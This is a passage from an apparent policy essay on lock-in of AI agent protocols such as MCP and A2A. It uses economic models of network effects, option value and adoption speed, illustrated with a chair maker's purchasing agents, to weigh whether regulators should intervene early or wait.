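where *a* and *b* are what the technologies would be worth to that adopter with no other users, and *r* is the value that each existing user adds. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if *r*(*m* − *n*) is greater than *b* − *a*, which means that A's lead must exceed (*b* − *a*)/*r*.

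In an invented example, a firm is choosing between two protocols for purchasing agents. Ignoring other users, it values A at 80 units and B at 100. Each existing user of a protocol adds 0.1 units to its value. The critical lead, at which A's extra users offset the firm's preference for B, is therefore 20/0.1 = 200 users. If A has 1,000 users and B has 700, A is worth 80 + 100 = 180 units to the firm and B is worth 100 + 70 = 170, so the firm picks A.

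If the firms that favour A prefer it by the same 20 units, A's lead at first rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. On average, it takes about 40,000 arrivals for one protocol to get more than 200 ahead (201², by the standard result for such counts). From then on, every newcomer chooses the leader, whatever its own preference, and the lead only grows. Which protocol wins depends on the order in which firms happen to arrive. Stronger network effects shorten the wait. If each user adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of more than 100 is enough, and the average wait falls to about 10,000 arrivals.

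Market share gives almost no warning of lock-in. With 40,000 firms and a lead of 200, A has 50.25% of the market and B has 49.75%, yet B is about to lose every future customer. This is partly an artefact of the model's assumption that the ten-thousandth user adds as much value as the tenth. The chair maker needs a handful of good castor suppliers and gains very little from the ten-thousandth. Where the benefits level off, a large lead in users may never outweigh a strong preference, and two protocols can survive side by side.

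Adopters in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice. Suppose they could, and that 1,000 firms all use A but each prefers B by 20 units. Each firm gets 80 + 100 = 180. If they all moved to B, each would get 200, but a firm that moves alone gets only about 100, so nobody goes first. The remaining firms would want to follow only after 400 had moved, when both protocols would be worth 140 to their users. The early movers would be worse off than before until 800 firms had moved. These figures exclude the cost of the engineering work needed to switch.

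### Whether harmful lock-in is common

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, think harmful lock-in is much rarer than the model suggests. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the usual example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survives although the later Dvorak layout is faster. They found the evidence for Dvorak's superiority weak, and some of it came from tests that Dvorak himself was probably involved in.

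Their general argument is that if a switch is worth more than it costs, somebody can make money by organising it. If moving costs each firm 15 units in the invented example, the owner of B could pay that cost for everyone, charge each firm 18 for using B, and leave both the firms and itself better off. Arthur's model has no such owner, because he assumed that no company sponsors either technology. If moving costs each firm 25 units, nobody can organise a profitable switch. The firms may regret how things turned out, but they are right to stay where they are because switching would now cost more than it is worth.

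Agent protocols fit this argument. A few large companies can coordinate far more easily than a thousand equal ones. OpenAI adopted MCP across its products in March 2025, four months after its rival Anthropic released it, and that one decision moved a large part of the market to MCP. A program can also support two protocols at once, so a firm can try a new one without giving up the old one. And it would be hard to name a better tool protocol that MCP has kept out. Researchers in the 1990s designed agent languages with much richer rules for expressing meaning, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, but these had failed long before MCP existed. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attributes their limited use to handcrafted vocabularies that were rigid and hard to fit to the web.

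The argument also has a gap. MCP is free and a foundation runs it, so the owner of a successor could not easily charge for the benefits of switching. Someone would have to pay for the move out of a general interest in a healthy market. Large AI companies may have such an interest, but it is a weaker motive than collecting fees.

The evidence for lock-in is better for particular features of MCP than for the whole protocol. MCP's maintainers deprecated SSE, an early way of carrying messages to remote servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 8,401 projects, found that client programs still used SSE widely, while adoption of its replacement had reached only 27.9%. These findings may overstate inertia, because the study also classed more than half of the projects as low-value or abandoned. There is little reason to update a program that nobody uses,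 and little harm in leaving it alone.

The protocol's login method is a more worrying case. Bucknall and colleagues report that MCP introduced optional authorisation in March 2025 using Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register itself with a server when it connects. Many developers lacked the expertise to implement it correctly. Researchers who tested real servers found a flaw in 96.6% of them, and some of the flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes. In November 2025 the maintainers moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback to avoid breaking existing connections.

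Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning is less reassuring in a case like this, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. If an attacker steals a code, the victim is the account's owner, who has no say in which login method the server uses. An entrepreneur can profit from preventing losses to the protocol's adopters, but the adopters don't take harm to others into account. A switch that would bring a net benefit overall may therefore not benefit anyone who could make it happen.

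A second limit concerns what counts as harmful. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis set aside cases where people chose sensibly given what they knew and later regretted it. They criticize only cases where people knew of a better option and could have had it, but failed to get it. That makes sense for economists looking for market failures, but the cases they set aside are the ones that concerned Collingridge, in which nobody could have known about the harm while the choice was still easy to change. The dilemma therefore remains even if they are right that the cases they criticize are rare.

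No one has yet proven that MCP as a whole is an inferior standard that people cannot escape. Bucknall and colleagues argue only that the conditions for a security deficit are present, not that MCP has built one up. Anyone who suspects harmful lock-in should look at individual features and ask who bears the burden of keeping them.

### Counting what depends on each protocol

Bucknall and colleagues report that there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

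Stein's figure counts only potential servers. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no other user had marked with a star, entries that were documentation or unrelated code, and entries that did not clearly describe any tools. That left 19,388 servers, only 3,854 of which Stein could match to download records. Growth to 19,388 in 15 months is still very fast, but a folder of code is weaker evidence of commitment than an internet host in the 1980s, which was a computer that an institution had bought and connected.

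MCP has kept growing. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in its public registry in August 2026. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, MCP's lead maintainers, report more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits (ready-made code for building connections) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. A year earlier, the monthly figure was just over 90 million.

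The 700 million downloads far exceed the number of programmers, because each installation counts as a download. Stein's typical case is a developer who adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A team that sets up a fresh machine every morning can record 365 downloads a year with one agent that may never call the tool. Stein thinks the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Counts of servers are misleading in a different way, because they treat all servers alike, even though most unofficial ones could disappear without many people noticing. Companies' official servers held under 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but had 58% of the downloads.

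Download counts can also understate dependence. Stein's data leave out cached copies, private mirrors, remote servers, and the ready-made connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot. The chair maker could rely on MCP for every order without adding to the download count.

Counting calls is a better measure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled in August alone. The post does not give the January level, so the figure shows how fast calls grew but gives little idea of how many there were. It does give a volume for one firm, the email service Resend, which passed a million calls in a month, a modest average of about 23 a minute.

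Even a count of calls doesn't measure how much depends on a protocol. That requires a share, such as the percentage of a company's orders that would fail without it. One available figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Stein cites a study in which tool calls, whether or not they used MCP, rose to about 15% of the text that models processed there by late 2025. Similarly, the number of public MCP servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026, but that count doesn't measure how much money agents move. Stein suggests that financial authorities track agents' share of all transactions. A regulator could get that number from payment firms if they labelled transactions that agents start.

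Dependence also varies by trade. Servers for software development and other IT work accounted for about 90% of the downloads in Stein's data. Servers for business management, finance and customer service, the group closest to the chair maker's purchasing, accounted for 5%. MCP may therefore be hard to change for programmers while still fairly easy to change for purchasing staff. This difference will not last if office software comes with MCP built in, as coding tools already do.

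A2A is at a much earlier stage. Although Google launched it with the support of more than 50 technology partners (*A2ABreak*, 2026), the open network of agents that could find and hire one another barely exists. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for Agent Cards and collected 310, about one for every 116,000 domains. The scan would not find cards that companies share privately, and two large firms that trade through A2A every day might publish nothing. But if someone discovered a serious fault in the public Agent Card, only a few hundred owners would have to change theirs.

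### What it would take to replace a layer

A widely used technology may still be easy to replace if something else can do its job. Yuan and colleagues compare 18 protocols for agent communication and explain why one cannot simply replace another. Most are good at delivering messages and standardizing their format, but do little to make sure that both sides understand a message in the same way. An agent that receives "book a flight to Springfield" can parse the request perfectly and still choose the wrong Springfield. Developers deal with this in prompts and extra code written for each application, so a company that changes protocol may have to rewrite and retest parts of its system unrelated to the protocol's official features.

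The following table applies this to the castor order. The last column is a judgement as of late 2026.

| Layer | What the chair maker could use instead | What it would have to redo | Hard to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Another company's model | Instructions and tests | Slightly |
| Agent software | Another supplier's product | Spending limits, approval steps, staff training | Moderately |
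| MCP | A separate connection to each system | Every connection, and the checks that staff have built on them | Very in software development, moderately in purchasing |
| A2A | Email or the supplier's ordering website | Very little | Hardly |
| Identity | Contracts and accounts that staff set up by hand | Very little, since no common system dominates | Hardly |
| Payment | An invoice and a bank transfer | Approval and bookkeeping steps | Hardly for new agent services, very for the bank networks beneath them |

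Maintainers more often need to revise a layer and get people to use the new version than to replace it outright. MCP's maintainers attempted this in July 2026 with what Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls its biggest update since launch. The original design suited one application exchanging messages with one program on the same computer over a lasting connection. As traffic grew, this design became awkward for large services, because some servers had to keep track of earlier requests and their owners had to route later ones back to the same machine. In the new version, each request contains everything a server needs to answer it, so any free server can handle it.

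The maintainers were still able to change a basic part of the design 20 months after launch. This is evidence against the idea that MCP has already become hard to change, although this change was unusually likely to succeed because it saved money for the companies that had to adopt it. A safeguard that costs its adopters money and mainly protects other people would be a harder test. Companies also still have to move existing systems to a new version after it is published, and speakers at the foundation's conference in October were due to explain how they were doing this. Recording the share of calls that still use the old version each month would show how long a change to MCP takes.

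The servers change easily, perhaps too easily. Kraishan compared successive versions of servers in the public registry and found that 51.1% of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised. About 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had kept the same name but redirected their connection to a different host, which MCP never flags to programs already using the server. A shared protocol can therefore be hard to change even while the servers people connect through it change from week to week. This is a bad combination for the chair maker, which cannot easily leave the protocol or rely on a supplier's server staying the same.

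All these indicators are attempts to estimate what Collingridge called the control cost of a decision, which is the cost of applying a remedy once the decision turns out to be mistaken. Companies can measure it directly on a small scale. The chair maker could pick one supplier, replace the MCP connection with a direct one, and record the hours of work, the number of other systems that broke and the days until orders ran normally. If ten firms of different sizes did this once a year, a regulator would have better evidence than any count of downloads. The results would still underestimate the control cost of a change across the whole market, because a firm that switches alone does not have to compete with other switching firms for the time of suppliers and engineers.

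### Who has the authority to make a change

A change that takes little work may still be slow if nobody has the authority to order it. Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in them. They designed the tiers for managing risk, but the tiers also show who can change a shared rule and how.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the chair maker's purchasing agent exchanges messages only with the company's stock agent, the company can replace the protocol between them at any time without anyone else's consent, and can confirm the change by checking its own systems.

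Under federated governance, several organisations share a framework that they either agree among themselves or accept from an intermediary. For example, the operator of an online marketplace for furniture parts could require every agent to use a new login method from 1 March and shut out those that do not. How quickly the framework can change depends on the agreement between the members and on whether the operator is willing to lose some of them.

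In open environments, agents meet parties they don't know through public infrastructure, and nobody can require all of them to adopt a change. Even MCP's lead maintainers, who make the final decisions about its specification, cannot stop the owner of a public server from deviating from it.

The tiers describe deployments, so one protocol can belong to all three at once. MCP is easy to change inside the chair maker, harder in the marketplace and hardest on the open internet, although the specification is the same in each. Whether it is "too late" to change MCP therefore depends on where it is deployed. Most organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 used agents internally or under tight restrictions, so much of today's use is where change is easiest.

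A company's tier also depends on how it chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are. The chair maker can deal with unknown suppliers through a marketplace, where an operator can order a repair, instead of over the open internet. The marketplace charges fees and has fewer suppliers. A regulator worried about the open tier can track how fast firms move into it, which is probably a better early sign of lost control than the number of agents.

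### Conventions that nobody has written down

All these indicators require something definite to count, such as a protocol with a name, a version number and a list of maintainers. But agents can also come to depend on unwritten habits. For instance, purchasing and sales agents might come to treat a second offer as final, or "30 days" as 30 working days. Such habits seem most likely to form where protocols leave meaning open, and Yuan and colleagues find that most protocols do.

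*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions without a written standard. The experiment used the naming game, which Flint and colleagues later used to study the effect of group size. In the basic version, 24 agents running the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings. The instructions did not mention the group, and agents earned no points for agreement across it.

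The groups agreed on a single letter anyway. Groups using three of the four models did so by about the fifteenth round, while those using the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed. An agent that had matched its partner nearly always repeated the successful letter, and one that had failed nearly always changed to its partner's. Once every agent's five-meeting memory held only successes with the same letter, the convention normally held indefinitely, a small-scale form of lock-in that came from memory rather than investment.

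The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions. They took groups that had settled on one of two letters and planted agents that always played the other. The share of planted agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. One group abandoned its letter without any planted agents. Each model drifted towards one of the two letters during play, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start, and conventions based on the favoured letter were much harder to overturn. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

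The range partly reflects the method, since the model with the 2% result played in larger groups and with a shorter memory than the others. But the differences between the two letters appeared within single models, so a regulator cannot use one threshold for all conventions, even among agents that run the same model. A low threshold would let a standards body correct a bad convention with a few well-placed agents, but it would also let a fraudster introduce one as easily.

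Critics objected that the results could be data leakage, with the models repeating what they had read about the naming game in their training data. They also argued that the game's rules made it trivial for an agent to stick to a word once it had matched. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they had deliberately used a standard setting, and that the critics had overlooked the tipping points and the unequal chances of the different words. This seems to answer the second objection, because a rule that makes agents repeat successes does not explain why one letter should be so much harder to dislodge than another. The first is harder to dismiss, because a model that has read about the naming game may coordinate well in it but less well over payment terms, which resemble nothing in that literature.

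The experiments differ from commerce in other ways that affect how hard a convention would be to change. Every agent in a group ran the same model, any agent could meet any other, and no letter was better for one side than for the other. But a real chair maker deals repeatedly with the same few suppliers, so a habit could survive among them after the rest of the market had dropped it. Suppliers would also have a reason to defend a convention that "30 days" means working days, because it gives them longer to deliver.

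## Deciding whether to intervene now or wait

A regulator may know roughly which harms purchasing agents could cause and how hard each layer would be to change. It still has to decide whether to restrict agents now or let companies continue while everyone learns more. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, when they analyzed it for decisions about land use.

### Option value

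Clearing a forest for farmland is permanent, while leaving it alone keeps both choices open. If people will know more next year about what the forest is worth, clearing it today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The value of keeping that chance is called option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced it for decisions like this one in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

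Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. Let *B*(0, θ) be the benefit in the second period of having left the forest alone and *B*(1, θ) the benefit of clearing it, where θ stands for whatever is still unknown. The option value is

E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]}

The first term is what people can expect if they learn θ before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose now by averaging over the possible values of θ. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows θ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it. It is zero if nothing they could learn about θ would change their choice.

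Intervening now can be better than waiting even when option value is positive. Going ahead gives up that value, but the benefits of an early start may outweigh the loss (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). There is also nothing to gain from delay if the ignorance will never be resolved (OECD, *Quasi-option value*).

Agent infrastructure becomes more entrenched while regulators wait, unlike a forest, which stays as it is while people decide what to do with it. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but lets irreversible warming continue. A regulator therefore has to compare how hard it would be to reverse the rule with how hard it would be to reverse the deployment. A temporary limit on what agents may spend without approval is usually easier to lift than a widely used protocol is to withdraw, but a licensing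 regime with its own staff and consultants may not be any easier to undo.

### A two-period example

In an invented example, a furniture trade association is deciding whether its members should adopt a new protocol for purchasing agents. The protocol would save them £10 million a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that it has a flaw that criminals would learn to exploit in the second year, causing £90 million of harm. Using the protocol widely for a year would reveal any flaw, just in time for the members to withdraw it at a cost of *K*. Collingridge called this the control cost.

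If the members adopt now, they save 10 in the first year. In the second year they save another 10 if the protocol is safe and pay *K* if it is not. Adopting now is therefore worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*K* = 18 − 0.2*K*

This holds for *K* up to 80. Keeping a flawed protocol would leave them with a net loss of 90 − 10 = 80, so if withdrawal meant a larger loss, they would keep the protocol and put up with the harm. Adopting now would then be worth 2.

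The alternative is to spend the first year on a small pilot that costs 1 and reveals any flaw, then adopt in the second year if the protocol is safe. This is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Without the pilot, adopting in the second year would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −8, so the members would never adopt and would get nothing. The option value is therefore 8, before subtracting the cost of the pilot.

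| Cost of withdrawal (*K*) | Adopt now | Pilot that finds every flaw | Pilot that finds half of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 7 | −1 |
| 40 | 10 | 7 | −1 |
| 55 | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| 70 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| 80 or more | 2 | 7 | −1 |

The pilot gives up the first year's savings of 10 and costs 1, but it removes a 20% chance of having to pay *K*. It is therefore better when 0.2*K* is more than 11, which means *K* is more than 55. Savings in later years do not change this, since the members get them either way.

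The last column shows what happens if the pilot misses half of the flaws. After a clean result, there is still a one in nine chance that the protocol is flawed, so adopting it is worth 10 − 90/9 = 0, the same as not adopting. The members lose 1 by running the pilot and gain nothing from the result, so adopting now is better at every *K*. In this example, a pilot has to find about 69% of flaws before it can be better than adopting now, however large the loss from withdrawing.

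The decision therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to go back and whether a small trial can show what will happen on a large scale. The chair maker can switch off its own purchasing agent in an afternoon, so fear of being stuck gives it little reason to wait. A protocol that links thousands of companies is harder to reverse. But a small trial of the protocol is worth running only if it would reveal the harm, and some effects appear only in larger groups, as in one of the naming experiments.

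The example optimistically assumes that the warning comes before the harm. If criminals found the flaw first, easy withdrawal would only limit the damage.

A single company deciding when to deploy AI may not consider harm to others. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, pilot it or wait while the technology improves. A firm that deploys earns money at once, but its system may capture only part of later improvements. If that part is small, faster expected progress can justify delaying full deployment. A pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The model covers only the firm's own profits, so a company that follows it might run an excellent pilot and learn nothing about the effect on its suppliers. A regulator that wants to know about such effects will have to ask for measurements or pay for them.

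### How fast to adopt a risky technology

The trade association could only adopt everywhere or nowhere. Economists have also modelled gradual adoption, and their advice differs because they assume different things about how people learn of harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and that some sectors will be unable to switch back. They also assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, however many sectors have adopted. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. If μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous and λ is the rate at which a disaster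 would arrive, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the new technology slowly, starting in the least dangerous sectors, and to speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Adoption takes longer in the second case because a faster-improving technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay loses little of its benefit, most of which lies far in the future.

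Left alone, firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the most dangerous uses can be the most profitable. Taxing every sector at the same rate slows adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can always do better than leaving firms alone by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

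The 40-year figure should not be taken as advice about agents. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses little. Under that assumption, the model's formula implies that even the safest sector would wait about 18 years. If the new technology were more than 25% better at the start, that sector would adopt it at once.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people learn about harm only if the technology is adopted. In the two-period model, adoption brings a benefit *b* per unit and, with probability μ, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

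Suppose first that people can reverse adoption. If they could not learn, they should adopt only when μ is below *b/d*. Because they can, they should adopt fully whenever

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

where δ is the value today of a pound in the second period. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but solving the expression in its proof for μ gives a plus.) With *b* = 10, *d* = 50 and δ = 0.9, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 20% to 32%. People accept an expected loss in the first period because they will know what to do in the second.

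If adoption is permanent, partial adoption is often best. With the same numbers and an 18% probability of harm, people who could not learn would adopt fully, but in Gans's equations the ability to learn lowers the best level of adoption to about 58%. At 22%, people who could not learn would refuse the technology, but the ability to learn raises the best level to about 44%.

Environmental economists had the same disagreement in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann faced the objection that people sometimes learn about a development only by going ahead with it. They agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but thought it less common than the critics supposed. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but researchers can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without clearing it. They added that learning justifies only as much development as it requires,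 which may be a few test wells rather than a hundred.

Agent ecosystems contain both kinds of case. This table gives one example of each combination, and the advice that follows from the two models.

| | Tests can reveal the harm | Only real use can reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | One company's agent overspends. Learning gives no reason to hurry or to hold back the rollout. | Suppliers compete on speed of reply while few of them use A2A. Adopt sooner, to find out. |
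| Hard to undo | MCP's login method has a flaw. Delay until the tests are done. | Agents settle on an unwritten payment convention. Adopt partly, and watch. |

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning fits harms that come from the software itself, since researchers can study those without waiting for the market. It fits badly when the harms depend on how suppliers, customers or criminals react. Gans notes that researchers can find a technology's direct effects in a laboratory, but not what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about law, that risks often emerge when people use agents in new settings or give them new powers.

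Acemoglu and Lensman's model treats reversibility in a way that fits MCP's use among programmers better than Gans's does, since some users could switch back and others could not. But neither model includes network effects. In both, a sector's chance of getting stuck does not depend on how many others have adopted, whereas leaving a protocol becomes harder for a company as more of its suppliers use it. This is a reason to adopt shared protocols more slowly than Gans recommends, but not a reason to slow the deployment of an agent within one company.

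Harm also may not become steadily easier to see as adoption grows. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a model in which the quality of AI-assisted work rises at first, then falls beyond a critical level of adoption, because errors spread while people lose the ability to check for them. This is a theoretical possibility, not a measurement. If the model is right, a partial rollout would show only improvement until adoption passed the critical level, and by then the rollout might be hard to reverse.

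*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm deciding how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. People learn about the technology both by using it and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a speed limit, which is a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds however the firm learns, and the regulator never has a reason to go back on the policy.

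A speed limit for purchasing agents might cap the value of orders they can place each month without human approval. The regulator would raise the cap after a quarter without incident and otherwise hold it. A limit like this is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to know what companies know. The regulator does need its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous. It also needs a way to measure scale, but few payment records currently show whether an agent placed the order.

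### Precaution, permissionless innovation and resilience

Officials tend to decide whether to intervene by following a general rule about who has to prove what, and rarely by solving models. Three such rules dominate the debate about AI.

The strict form of the precautionary principle, which Thierer criticises, puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Under the weaker form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This weaker form is close to reasoning about option value because it includes both irreversibility and cost. Even if withdrawal were free, the strict form would require the trade association to reject its protocol and give up an expected gain of 18.

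Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on the people who want to stop a technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends it as the better default, under which innovation goes ahead until it demonstrably causes harm and legal restrictions follow. Thierer, who gave the idea its best-known defence, argues that precaution threatens long-run prosperity. The approach has much in its favour where harm appears only in use and people can undo the damage, which is the case that Gans analyses. But by the time anyone can demonstrate the harm of an entrenched protocol, thousands of companies may depend on it, making it hard to change. This is the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma. In the two-period example, the rule gives the right answer when *K* is below 55 and the wrong one above it, provided that the pilot works.

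Governments differ on how early to intervene. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under official supervision and the authorities can suspend a test that threatens health, safety or rights. Like other pilots, sandboxes are limited in scale. A sandbox can show how one company's agent treats the suppliers taking part, but probably not what happens when every supplier has an agent.

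In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy and deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They oppose drastic measures to control a future superintelligence because, if AI turns out to be a normal technology, they think such measures would make its ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse.

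Suppose the furniture makers become more resilient by keeping a second way of ordering parts and buying insurance against fraud, and that this reduces the harm of a flawed protocol from 90 to 30. They would then lose only 20 in the second year by keeping the flawed protocol, so adopting now is worth at least 18 − 0.2 × 20 = 14. That is twice the value of the perfect pilot, however much withdrawal costs. Gans similarly finds that when adoption is reversible and people learn by doing, those who spend more on reducing harm gain less from learning about it early.

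This is a strong argument, and it does not depend on the forecast of slow change. That forecast looks doubtful for some kinds of agent, because ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools grew nearly a hundredfold between January and August 2026. Faster change leaves less time to notice a problem, so being able to survive one becomes more useful. However, resilience works only for harms that people can recover from, and it costs money before anyone knows whether they will need it. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to close the second ordering channel after two years without problems.

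Each rule therefore suits particular conditions, and an official could apply all of them to different layers of the same ecosystem. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that regulators treat their own rules as provisional too, and judge them by their effects on the whole system. This is sensible, though a rule that might change every year gives companies little reason to redesign their software around it. Regulators also can't count on being able to act later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy, advises governments to act during policy windows, the periods when new rules are politically possible. If a window is about to close, regulators who wait in order to keep their options open will lose the chance to use it.

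### When nobody knows the probabilities

A fundamental objection to the two-period example is that the 20% is made up. Someone deciding under ignorance has no such number. The formal models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo have the same problem, because they all start from a known probability that the technology is dangerous.

The objection rules out reading the results as instructions. But the calculation can still show how high the probability of a flaw, *p*, would have to be to change the decision. A perfect pilot beats adopting now when *pK* is more than 11, so the break-even probability is 11/*K* (for *K* up to 80).

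| Cost of withdrawal (*K*) | The pilot is better if the probability of a flaw is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | Never |
| 20 | 55% |
| 40 | 27.5% |
| 70 | 16% |

One official might put the chance of a flaw at 5% and another at 50%. If withdrawal would mean a loss of 20, both should adopt now despite their disagreement. If the loss would be 70, their estimates lead to different decisions, and it's worth spending resources on evidence about the flaw. If the loss would be 10 or less, adopting now is at least as good as piloting or refusing, whatever the probability. This quantifies Collingridge's case for decisions that can be corrected with little loss.

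Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies similar reasoning to proposals for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. Nobody knows this, so Gan asks how productive it would have to be. In the paper's scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger about 57-fold. At the assumed productivity this takes at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed. A regulator still has to judge whether it can rule out productivity that low, but this is easier than estimating the exact value. The threshold's reliability also depends on the scenario's other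 numbers, which come from one organisation's judgements.

Thresholds don't help with harms that nobody has listed. One way to handle these is to add a residual state for everything that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) explains that a cautious choice can then be justified if two conditions hold. People must be able to put a lower bound on how much better the cautious choice would do in the residual state. That bound, multiplied by the weight they give the state, must also exceed the bolder choice's advantage in the states they can list.

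In the furniture example with *K* = 20, adopting now beats the pilot by 7. If a surprise would leave the members at least 100 worse off under adoption than under the pilot, the pilot becomes the better choice once they give surprises a weight of more than about 7%. This still depends on the figure of 100, which nobody can estimate. A surprise could also favour adoption, for instance if the old ordering system failed and only the members with agents could still buy parts.

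People can sometimes limit harm that they cannot estimate. If the chair maker gives its agent a prepaid account holding £50,000, the agent cannot overspend by more than that, even if it has a fault that nobody foresaw. The account does not limit harm to other companies, or harm that arises from thousands of agents acting at once. A regulator could limit those harms, without having to list them first, by capping the share of an industry's orders that agents may place. But if some harms appear only above the cap, nobody will learn about them until the cap is raised, so the regulator should raise it in steps small enough to reverse.

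## Using early standards to keep later control possible

A regulator can cap the share of orders that agents place only if somebody can tell which orders came from agents. If agent protocols included a label for this, every company that adopted them would supply the information, and a regulator could use it years later for purposes the label's designers never considered. Entrenchment would help, because the network effects that make a protocol hard to replace would also make the label hard to avoid.

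Number plates work this way. Britain has required them on cars since 1904 so that the police could trace the owners. Cameras in London now read the plates to charge people who drive older, more polluting cars. For this to work, lawmakers in 1904 only had to foresee that officials would sometimes need to find out who owned a car, which was much easier to predict than air pollution. The precautions built into aviation, one of Parson's success stories, follow a similar principle.

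### What a later regulator could act through

Chan and colleagues divide agent infrastructure into three functions: attributing actions to agents and the people behind them, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

Attribution starts with identity binding, which links an agent to a legally responsible person or company. Chan and colleagues add an agent ID, which identifies one running copy of an agent. Suppose the chair maker's purchasing agent creates three sub-agents to approach different suppliers, and one of them starts flooding suppliers with requests. A login token only shows each supplier which account is logged in to its own service. A shared ID could also connect the sub-agent's activity at different suppliers and trace it back to the agent that created it.

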